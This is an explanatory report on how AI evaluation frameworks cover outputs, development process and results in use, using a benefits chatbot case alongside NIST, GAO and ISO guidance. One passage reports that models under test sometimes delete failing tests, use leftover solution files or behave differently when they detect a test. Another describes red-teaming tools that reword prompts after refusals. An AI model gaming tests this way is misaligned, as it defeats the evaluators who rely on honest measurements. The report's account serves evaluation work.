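# How far AI evaluation frameworks cover design and deployment as well as model outputs

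## What an AI evaluation can examine

AI evaluation means finding out whether an AI system does what it should, and whether the people behind it have built and run it properly. Companies evaluate their own systems, which customers, regulators, researchers and journalists may also evaluate. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration summarises public comments, gives three reasons to evaluate: to improve an organisation's internal processes, to assure outsiders that a system deserves trust, and to check specific claims about it. Some evaluations measure only how accurately a system performs its task, while others examine the governance of a whole company.

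Evaluators use frameworks (structured sets of aims, questions or requirements), toolkits (software, templates or checklists for carrying out an evaluation) and benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models). With any of these, they can examine three things. An *output* is what a model or system produces for a given input, such as an answer, a score or an action. The *process* is the decisions, activities and controls by which people design, build, deploy and monitor the system. A *result in use* is the deployed system's effect on its users, other people it affects and the organisation running it. A good mark on one does not guarantee a good mark on the others.

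### A benefits chatbot, examined three ways

In a hypothetical case, a county agency commissions a chatbot to help caseworkers guide people through applications for food and housing benefits. The vendor loads it with policy manuals and tests it on 500 questions about the eligibility rules, and it answers 92% correctly. No one asks the caseworkers what they need. They would have said that they already know most of the rules and spend their afternoons chasing missing payslips and letters from landlords.

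An evaluator who runs an output test asks the chatbot questions and marks its answers. She finds that the system is good, though perhaps weak on the rules for students, but she cannot learn from the marks that the caseworkers have little use for it.

A second evaluator carries out a process check, which uses documents and interviews to determine whether the team took certain steps. He finds no record of any conversation with caseworkers and no account of how they look up answers today. He also learns that the vendor's own engineers wrote the test questions. Because the check doesn't involve running the model, he cannot say whether the chatbot's answers are right.

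A third evaluator waits six months and compares offices that have the chatbot with offices that don't. She finds that most caseworkers stopped opening it after the first few weeks, and that applications take as long as before and contain as many errors. She knows the project failed, but she needs the process check to find the probable reason.

Even a chatbot's output score can depend on how researchers ask the questions. Nava, a US public benefit corporation, built a chatbot of this kind for caseworkers in Los Angeles. To study such tools, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions on California's food assistance rules. On 89 of these questions, Nava's chatbot scored 85% in the multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

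They then gave 125 caseworkers a 45-question assessment. Caseworkers working alone got 49% right. Those who saw prepared suggestions that were 96 to 100% accurate got about 76% right, still well below the accuracy of the suggestions. On a harder subset of questions, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right less than 20% of the time. Caseworkers also could not judge how accurate the suggestions were. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

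This experiment tests much more than outputs, but it does not cover results in use. The caseworkers were not working with clients, and Gosciak and colleagues did not measure whether more people ended up with benefits. Evidence from real work comes from the developer's own report, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, in which Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot. They sent it an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined as the pilot went on. The findings were inconclusive on whether the chatbot lightened the caseworkers' load.

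Nava studied caseworkers' needs before building, so it avoided the vendor's mistake in the invented case, but others have made it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examines a large firm's document-tagging tool, whose developers had not properly consulted its intended users. One of the tool's designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and it never reached deployment.

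### The stages of an AI system's life

Failing to consult users is a mistake at the very beginning, before any data or model exists. To say where in a system's life an evaluation looks, one needs names for the stages. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, a review of more than 220 tools, divide the AI lifecycle into nine:

- Value proposition: working out what problem the system should solve, and whether using AI would improve on the present arrangement.
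- Problem formulation: turning that need into technical choices, including how the AI will fit into the wider system.
- Data collection: selecting or gathering data, with decisions about how to sample, label and link it.
- Data processing: cleaning and standardising the data so that a model can use it.
- Statistical modelling: choosing a type of model and fitting it to the data.
- Testing: checking that the software runs correctly and copes with varied inputs.
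- Validation: judging whether performance, including accuracy and fairness, meets the thresholds for deployment.
- Deployment: putting the model into the larger system in which people make decisions.
- Monitoring: recording how the model behaves over time and responding if it gets worse.

In the hypothetical case, the 92% score falls under validation, the lack of discussion with caseworkers falls under value proposition, and the drop in use falls under monitoring.

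Practitioners told Kim and colleagues that, in practice, development blends the listed stages together or goes back to earlier ones. The list also fits best where an organisation trains its own model. An agency that buys a chatbot built on another company's language model does no statistical modelling. Some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted to skip or replace stages in such cases, or to add a role for "integrators".

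An evaluation tool may be used at one stage but cover another. After deployment, for example, a user may read a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended use and measured performance, but the card describes the earlier modelling stage. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore sort tools by the stage they address, regardless of when people use them. "Reaching" a stage has the same sense here, so a questionnaire that staff fill in after launch reaches deployment only if some of its questions are about deployment.

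### Audit, assurance and other words with several meanings

The distinction between examining outputs and examining process has a long history in auditing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, sorts earlier work into two strands and complains that they seldom engage with each other. In a *technology-oriented audit*, the auditor gives a system different inputs and studies its outputs. In a *process-oriented audit*, the auditor examines the provider's governance and quality management: how it trains staff, assembles datasets, looks for a system's limits before release and monitors its behaviour afterwards.

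Outsiders can often audit a system's outputs without the provider's permission, and such audits are well suited to exposing discrimination. Mökander's examples include a study showing that systems for classifying faces by gender were markedly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Auditing how a system was developed usually requires the provider's cooperation, but it can trace bad behaviour to a source, such as an unrepresentative training set or careless testing. Mökander considers the two approaches compatible and wants auditors to combine them in one procedure.

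*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes process-oriented evaluation as the complete kind, because it exposes causes as well as faults. But it is complete only if the auditor also runs the system. Even perfect minutes of the benefits vendor's 50 meetings with caseworkers would not show how often its chatbot makes errors.

Kim and colleagues instead distinguish *audit* from *assurance*. They say an audit focuses on what a system produces, mostly happens after deployment, and is punitive, in that it identifies what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance also covers the process, runs throughout the lifecycle, and is constructive, with the assessor helping the organisation fix the problems found. They take this contrast from business accounting. That basis is weaker than it looks because, according to Mökander, financial auditors have assessed organisational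 processes and advised management on improving them since the 1980s. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both activities, and say they chose their wording deliberately.

Many others use these terms differently. Verma and colleagues use "audit" for assessment across the whole lifecycle, as do Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. Their audits cover a company's practices as well as its systems because they worry about "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They use "assurance" to mean a degree of confidence, and propose four AI Assurance Levels, at the highest of which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of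 AI Tools*, from the UK government's Evaluation Task Force, "assurance" instead means checking a tool's quality, safety and accuracy, which is close to what Kim and colleagues would call an audit.

In this report, an *audit* is an evaluation against set criteria that reports its findings to the audited organisation, the public or a regulator. *Assurance* is evaluation of both the process and its products across the lifecycle, to support justified trust and improvement. Either can be done by a third party, meaning an assessor outside the organisation that builds or deploys the system.

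"Outcome" is the most confusing of these words. Kim and colleagues use it for whatever a stage of development yields, including datasets, models and documentation. In the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (current version July 2025), outcomes are the early and medium-term results of using a tool. In its example of a hypothetical chatbot on a government website, "outputs" include the number of conversations and of issues resolved; "outcomes" are changes in calls to the call centre and in the time people spend getting what they need; and "impacts" are better user satisfaction and a more efficient department. A cleaned dataset is an outcome for Kim and colleagues but would hardly fit the guidance's definition. The claim that a framework "assesses outcomes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

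"Process" also has two meanings. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models that carry out long tasks through many actions, uses "process evaluation" for checking a model's intermediate reasoning and tool use, and "outcome evaluation" for checking its final solutions. In this report's terms, both are tests of outputs because they examine what the model produced, not how anyone built or governed it.

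### Four questions to ask of any framework

With the vocabulary fixed, one can ask the same things of every framework and toolkit:

1. What does it examine: outputs, process, results in use, or some mixture?
2. Which of the nine lifecycle stages does it reach?
3. What evidence does it accept? A test run, an internal document, an interview and a manager's signed statement are very different grounds for the same conclusion.
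4. Does it say what to do with the result? Operational guidance names who should act, what they should do, what evidence they should collect and what follows from a good or bad finding.

These questions are this reference's own, and no standards body issued them. Many frameworks have a narrower aim, so a "no" answer describes a framework's scope and is not a criticism. The questions overlap with five requirements that Kim and colleagues set for their own framework. The list above omits one of the five, proof that a framework is usable and effective, because it concerns the evidence behind a framework and not its contents.

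As a simple example, the 770-question benchmark examines outputs and goes as far as validation. Its evidence is one choice among four or five options, marked against an answer that two experts confirmed. If a chatbot scores 85%, the agency still has to decide whether that is good enough, and for what. Gosciak and colleagues separately suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

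### What different kinds of evidence can show

Reading a framework's text can settle most of the four questions, but the text shows only what its writers want evaluators to do. We need other evidence to tell whether anybody does it and whether it helps.

Systematic counts show where tools are plentiful and where they are scarce, but the results depend on which tools are included. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded high-level principles, methods for a single type of model and anything meant for governments. Counts of published tools also can't measure how many people use them. Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence of use, but they rely on what people say about their own work.

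Piloting a framework on a real system can show that the framework reveals problems, but it takes longer to show that the system improved afterwards. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, and one of the two systems they examined was already out of service.

Developers' disclosures contain what the company has decided to publish. Outside reviews are more independent, but according to Brundage and colleagues, most still rely on public information and public products, and developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

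To show that a tool caused a change, an evaluator needs a comparison. The UK guidance prefers random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the tool, because the groups should then differ, on average, only in whether they have it. The guidance also gives an example of a website chatbot evaluated without random assignment. Satisfaction rises and calls fall after the launch, but the department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier. The evaluators can therefore make a credible case that the chatbot contributed, but they cannot say by how much.

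The link from good process to good results in use is the hardest to establish. Kim and colleagues rely on the "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system later behaves. They say that confirming it rigorously would take long-running studies across many fields.

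## Toolkits that test what a system produces

Most toolkits for testing outputs are programs that run an AI system on chosen inputs and score its outputs. Some ask a model fixed sets of questions, some attack it to see whether it produces unwanted outputs, and some compare its results for different groups of people. They give an agency a quick and fairly cheap estimate of how often a system is right, provided the questions are sensible.

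### Benchmark runners, adversarial tools and fairness libraries

A *benchmark runner* is software that sends test questions to a model and scores the answers. A programmer could write a short script to do this, but a benchmark runner uses code that many people have already tested and corrected. Two examples are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from the Singapore foundation behind the testing framework AI Verify. Both include many public benchmarks, handle errors and log the results, and an evaluator can change one part of a test without rewriting the rest. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends such software because it reduces coding mistakes and makes results easier to reproduce. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and its guide appeared on the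 website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute in July 2026.

The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is another benchmark runner, and its users often adapt the tests. The catalogue in NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness* includes a version of the ARC-Challenge benchmark with 25 solved examples in the prompt and a version of CommonsenseQA with seven. A reader who sees only the benchmark's name can't tell which version produced the score.

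Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) applies seven metrics to each of 16 core scenarios, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Besides accuracy, the metrics include calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

*Adversarial testing tools*, such as PyRIT and Giskard, deliberately try to make a system fail. The tester picks something the system should never do, such as revealing a client's address, and the tool sends many prompts designed to make the system do it. Another model often writes the prompts and rewords them after each refusal. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but even a thousand unsuccessful ones don't rule it out, because a real attacker may try something else. A 3% success rate also doesn't mean that 3% of ordinary users will meet the problem, since they don't send those prompts.

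*Fairness libraries*, such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, are mostly for models that sort or score people. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from another. Demographic parity, which compares approval rates, would show a gap of 15 percentage points. Equalised odds, which compares error rates among people who would and wouldn't have repaid, could show no gap if the two groups repay at different rates. The library can calculate either measure, but someone at the bank has to decide which one matters.

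Both libraries also include methods for reducing a gap, such as giving some training records more weight or moving the cut-off for approval. They therefore cover data processing and statistical modelling, whereas benchmark runners and adversarial tools are mostly for testing and validation. Any of these tools can also help with monitoring if staff keep running them after launch.

### One run, step by step

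Evaluators first have to choose the test items. The International Network advises them to write down what they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks, record what each is meant to test, and read some of the items where they can. A benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score near the top, and a model's score may be too high if its training data included the questions.

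One remedy is to test models on data hidden from their developers, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in a voluntary programme it launched in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't ensure that they test the right things. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) criticize benchmarks built from tasks that nobody does, such as a patient telling a doctor about a sore elbow and then asking for option C. NIST likewise notes that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measured.

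Next, the evaluator prompts the system. Developers train a chat model on text in a particular layout, and El Filali and Bedar warn that the model may do badly if the test uses a different layout. Even spacing can change a score. The company that hosts the model can also affect the result, since two hosts may run the same model with different limits on input length.

Evaluators often try several prompts to get the best out of a model, which can inflate the score if they tune the prompts on the same questions they use for the reported result. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes at this stage. It suggests setting aside two to five items for first experiments, tuning the prompts on 70 to 80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the final run. With a 500-item test, this leaves only 100 to 150 items for the reported score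 and roughly doubles the margin of error compared with using all 500. The Network describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says evaluators with a very large set of items can tune on a smaller share.

The third step is scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the software can either let the model write an answer or compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and so on. Comparing probabilities takes little compute and is repeatable, but El Filali and Bedar say it may inflate the scores of models that suit the format. Nava's benefits chatbot also scored higher on multiple-choice questions than when it wrote its own answers.

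Free-form answers are harder to mark. Some older metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, so a false summary that uses the right words can score well. Many evaluators now use another language model to mark the answers. That model has its own biases, and the International Network wants evaluators to check its marks against human marks on a representative sample.

The evaluator then combines the marks into one score. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each item on any attempt and gets five independent attempts per item, its average score is 70%. If an item counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score is 99.8%. If all five must succeed, it is 17%. All three scores are correct, so readers can learn very little from one of them unless the report also states the rule used to calculate it.

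Finally, she reports the uncertainty. The usual method is to calculate the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. If a model gets 450 of 500 items right, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 87.4% to 92.6%.

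This formula can fail on small tests. For 18 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 77% to 103%. Small tests and AI judges are both common in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that people now urge developers to report 95% intervals without telling them what to do when the test is small or the judge is an AI.

A run can also go wrong in ways that an interval doesn't show. The International Network lists cases where models search for the answers online, delete a failing software test, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when they notice signs of a test. Evaluators therefore need to read transcripts as well as scores. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reviews tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, and reports that audits frequently find incomplete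 answer checks, exploitable test software and missing statistical tests.

### A correct score and a wrong expectation

Suppose the 500 items in the example are questions about eligibility for food assistance, and 25 of them concern students, for whom the rules are unusually complicated. The chatbot gets 15 of those 25 right. The agency then installs it in an office near a university, where 30% of the questions are about students.

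| Type of question | Test items | Right | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of real queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About students | 25 | 15 | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Other | 475 | 435 | 91.6% | 95% | 70% |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting each type by its share of real queries gives an estimated accuracy in that office of 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 91.6% ≈ 82%, well below the bottom of the 95% interval. The corresponding error rate of about 18% is nearly twice that implied by the headline score.

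The marking and arithmetic were correct. The interval accounts for chance in picking 500 questions from a larger pool in which 5% are about students, but the office has a different pool. A bigger test of the same kind would in a sense be worse, because it would make the agency more confident in the wrong number. With 5,000 items, the interval would shrink to between 89.2% and 90.8%.

Even the 82% is uncertain, because it depends heavily on 25 student questions. An interval that accounts for this runs from about 76% to 88%. For a more precise estimate, the evaluator would need more student questions, and she would have to know that students matter in this office. Once the chatbot is running, she could sample its logs. Before that, she would have to ask caseworkers what people ask them.

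So the choice of test items was a process decision that the score does not show. Someone checking the process could have caught it by asking where the items came from. If the evaluator had reported accuracy by type, the agency could also have spotted the weakness and done the weighting itself.

### Guidance on running a test

In 2026, NIST and the International Network both published advice on automated tests. One of the documents discusses what larger set of questions a score is supposed to describe, which is the issue about intervals that came up in the worked example.

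*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators tend to mix up. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the exact questions in the benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the broader universe of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. If the chatbot gives the same answers every time it takes the 500-item test, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 500 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The usual formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but that interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a particular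 benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is normally the useful comparison for anyone choosing between two products.

Keller and colleagues also test a method common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. But the method requires more assumptions about the data, though it offers some ways of checking them.

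It also shows patterns that an average score hides. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. On two tasks from another benchmark, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong each time, but were less consistent from one attempt to the next on the fallacies. A team could fix or avoid repeated errors more easily than errors that come and go.

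None of this solves the agency's problem in the worked example. A better statistical model gives a better estimate of generalized accuracy, but that is accuracy on questions *similar to those in the benchmark*, and the students in an office ask a different mix.

Another NIST document, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or assess AI systems. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The choice of pool belongs to the first part.

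*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft under which automated benchmarks are considered best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable. They work less well when tasks are subjective, change over time or have people in the loop. A caseworker using a chatbot is an example of the last kind. Under the draft, evaluators should also document how they will use the results, report standard errors or confidence intervals, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

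NIST seems not to have finished AI 800-2. In July, the International Network's guide still linked to the January draft, and the updates from NIST's AI centre in early December 2026 show no final version, though that list may be incomplete.

The International Network wrote its own guide to complement the NIST draft, with third-party evaluators in mind. Much of the practical advice in the step-by-step account above comes from it. It is frank about what it leaves out:

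- how to build a new test
- how to interpret results
- adversarial testing
- AI agents
- tests that need an expert to judge professional-level work
- how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can
- whether AI helps people do a task better than they could with, say, an internet search
- open-world evaluations, which it calls an emerging field

These limits are sensible for a short guide, and the authors recommend combining automated tests with other methods. But the list includes most of what the benefits agency would need to know. The second-last item, which researchers call an uplift study, would test whether caseworkers do better with the chatbot. NIST has since begun work on that subject too, and opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that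 US agencies now use for AI.

### Objections to the NIST draft

The comment period on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and two of the responses focus on what a benchmark score leaves out.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups wrote the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft guidance by examining whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different areas when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when the evaluator defines what to measure and why. An evaluator could follow every later instruction and still miss this discrimination, because existing benchmarks don't test for it.

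In the trial, automated scoring missed some made-up answers and some faults in the prompt templates, which people found by going through the raw data. NFHA worried that the company behind the AI judge might withdraw it, which would stop the whole test from working.

The groups want NIST to name discriminatory outputs as a type of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies. They ask for results broken down by protected group, for legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives, and for monitoring after deployment in fields such as housing and lending. They also ask NIST to recommend what to do if testing shows that a system causes harm or is unfit for its purpose.

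Some of this is a lot to expect of a document about benchmarks. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST can't use it to make anyone monitor a deployed system. NIST had also already said that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. But the central point still holds, because the draft does cover the choice of objectives. An evaluator who isn't prompted to think about discrimination may never test for it, which is the same problem as the missing student questions but with worse consequences.

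The second response concerns reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs that tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The researchers used 12 metrics, which cover consistency (whether the agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are).

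The researchers found that agents often handled technical breakdowns well but struggled with trivial changes in wording. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would complete. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary and say they used a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models they tested are also about a year old now, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed, but their argument about measurement doesn't depend on its size. Two agents can both score 70%, one by always failing the same three tasks in ten and the other by failing at random. An organisation can avoid giving the first agent those tasks, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

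The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times (they ran each five times) and to vary the wording and conditions. They also found that a faulty answer key distorts some of these measures more than it distorts accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed items with known grading errors from one customer-service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

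All this would still be output testing, but it would be more informative. The AI 800-3 method takes a similar approach by separating differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The main drawback is cost, since five runs cost about five times as much as one, and the International Network already says it is an open question which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

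NIST does not appear to have replied publicly to either letter, and it said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the feedback. Its later drafts go beyond benchmarks. They include the one on uplift and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is about building assessments of real-world impact. But NIST had promised further guidelines before anyone commented, so these drafts are not evidence that it accepted the objections.

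### What should follow from a score

The guidance explains in detail how to run a test but says almost nothing about what to do afterwards. The International Network gives numbers for dividing up the items and lists the settings to record, including the code version, but it gives no pass mark and treats the interpretation of results as out of scope. AI 800-3 helps evaluators state how sure they are of a score, but not judge whether the score is good enough. AI 800-2 comes closest by asking evaluators to document how they will use the results, though it leaves that decision to them. In their letters, NFHA and the Princeton University researchers both asked NIST to fill this gap. NFHA asked for recommended courses of action, and the researchers asked for reliability thresholds that would inform deployment, as they do in aviation.

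The International Network gives clear instructions for one kind of result. If a score differs substantially from the one the developer published, evaluators should investigate. If they find a bug, they should document it and consider rerunning the affected part. These steps address problems with the test, and the Network gives no further instructions for cases where the test was fine and the chatbot is bad.

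A universal pass mark would be hard to set because the accuracy an agent needs depends on how it is used. The Princeton researchers observe that 90% accuracy may be adequate for an agent that works alongside a person but inadequate for one that acts alone.

It could, however, tell organisations to decide what score is acceptable before they see the results. The glossary in the International Network's guide describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their objectives and methods before collecting data, as best practice. An agency could add to such a plan the lowest acceptable score for each type of question, the person who decides, and what happens if the system falls short. Otherwise, an agency that sees a score of 90% will be strongly tempted to treat 90% as the target.

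Regulators mostly call for AI evaluations without defining what makes them adequate. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but offers little guidance on what that means. Similarly, they note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the US calls for documented tests and metrics without specifying how much testing is enough. They consider this reasonable because detailed rules would soon be out of date. They think an evaluation should directly inform a decision to deploy a system, withdraw a change or refer the matter to someone more senior.

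Developers already work this way when they test for regressions. If a model drops 20 points on a familiar benchmark after a change to its training data, the exact score hardly matters, because the team knows something has broken and who has to fix it. An agency that buys a finished chatbot has no earlier score to compare with and often nobody responsible for acting on a bad one, and no toolkit can supply either.

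## Frameworks that examine how a system is built and run

Before an organisation receives a system's test scores, it needs to have made someone responsible for acting on bad ones. Process frameworks largely cover such arrangements, including who is responsible for a system, what problem it should solve, where its data came from and what staff will do if its performance gets worse. Several also call for tests of outputs.

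The frameworks differ greatly in how much they leave to the organisation. The best-known American framework is a set of voluntary aims, and nobody checks whether an organisation has met them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators will be able to fine some companies for lacking a quality management system.

### NIST's aims and suggestions

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. NIST describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and training across the organisation. "Map" covers context, including what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers what to do about the risks found.

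The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two describing a desired outcome. One item in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reads: "The organization's mission and relevant goals for AI technology are understood and documented." It doesn't specify who should understand them or what the document should contain, so the county agency with the benefits chatbot could probably satisfy it with a paragraph.

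Other items are more relevant to the agency's problems. One is that the people concerned supply the system's requirements, which would have meant talking to caseworkers. Another is that the organisation demonstrates performance under conditions similar to those in deployment, which should have led someone to notice the students near the university. A third is a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead. The framework therefore covers process and outputs, and it touches on results in use through items on user feedback and field data. It runs from the choice to use AI to the system's retirement, but has little on cleaning data or fitting a model.

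The Playbook, a companion website, is more concrete, with suggested actions, questions to document and further reading for each subcategory. For NIST's *Measure* function, it suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance, decide what to do if the system goes outside them, and record which risks they won't measure and why. For *Map*, it suggests that they look for alternatives that don't use AI and set a level of risk above which they will not deploy.

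The guidance on benchmark tests mostly leaves out these decisions. But NIST offers no limit of its own, and an agency that has never set one gets little help choosing a number.

According to its *Playbook FAQ*, NIST keeps the Playbook's suggestions "specific but not too granular" so that they remain non-prescriptive, and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few as they like. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes generality as an advantage for organisations that want to adapt a framework but a burden for those with no experience of the work.

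The organisation's own staff do all the work of applying NIST's framework, no outsider reviews their work, and there is no grade or certificate. Since NIST lets users select among the subcategories, a vendor could say that it uses the framework after adopting three of the 72. A customer should therefore ask which subcategories the vendor adopted.

Some of the items are also likely to change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text has a category on workforce diversity and an item on the environmental impact of training models. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment on 9 December 2026. The draft keeps the four functions.

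### GAO's instructions for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote its framework with auditors in mind. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 key practices under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to consider and procedures for checking the answers. In nearly all the governance and monitoring procedures, the auditor collects documents, reviews them and then interviews people.

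The first procedure for auditing how a system's monitoring is planned is to "collect monitoring plans, schedules, and related tracking documents for the AI system." The auditor then judges whether the planned frequency of checks is feasible and suits the use, and asks developers, engineers and programme managers about the plans. A junior auditor could start on these steps immediately, but would find it harder to know where to start on understanding an organisation's mission.

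If a GAO auditor had examined the benefits chatbot, the practice on clear goals would have required her to determine whether it did the job better than the agency's existing approach, and to interview end users. Under the practice on stakeholders, she would have looked for records of outreach and then asked the stakeholders what had been done with their views. The interviews matter because a vendor can easily produce minutes of a meeting that had no effect.

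GAO also discusses at length what happens after launch. Managers should have metrics for deciding when to retire a system and identify the conditions under which they could extend it to new places or tasks. Experts at GAO's forum warned that a system that succeeds in one region may do badly in another because the population differs. An organisation that buys its AI should make sure the contract gives access to the data, models and parameters, because otherwise the auditor may have no evidence to collect.

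GAO's framework, like NIST's, sets no standard of performance. The organisation decides how much a system's data or behaviour may drift, and the auditor checks that it has set a range that suits the risks. GAO explains that acceptable performance and exact criteria often depend on the use. The auditor therefore has to bring or negotiate the criteria, and the audit produces findings, not a mark or certificate.

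GAO drew the practices from a forum of 23 experts, 34 interviews and a review of 68 publications. It included a practice if at least two independent sources described it as important, and the forum's participants then commented on the draft. This is respectable evidence of what experts agreed on in 2020, but GAO did not test whether following the practices leads to better systems.

NIST's Playbook reuses some of GAO's questions word for word, including one about how the system helps the organisation meet its goals. NIST presents the question as something an organisation "can document", while GAO gives instructions for checking whether the answer is true.

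### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the only framework here written so that organisations can be certified against it. Like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, it is a management-system standard. Its requirements apply to the organisation, which must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The organisation decides which it needs and justifies leaving out the others in a "statement of applicability".

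The standard covers much of the same subject matter as NIST's framework. A NIST crosswalk pairs the framework's items on third-party risk with the standard's guidance on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. It also pairs the framework's item on incorporating user feedback into design with the standard's guidance on operation and monitoring. A company that has worked through one framework has probably done part of the work for the other. But the crosswalk matches the documents by topic, and their requirements on the same topic can differ greatly.

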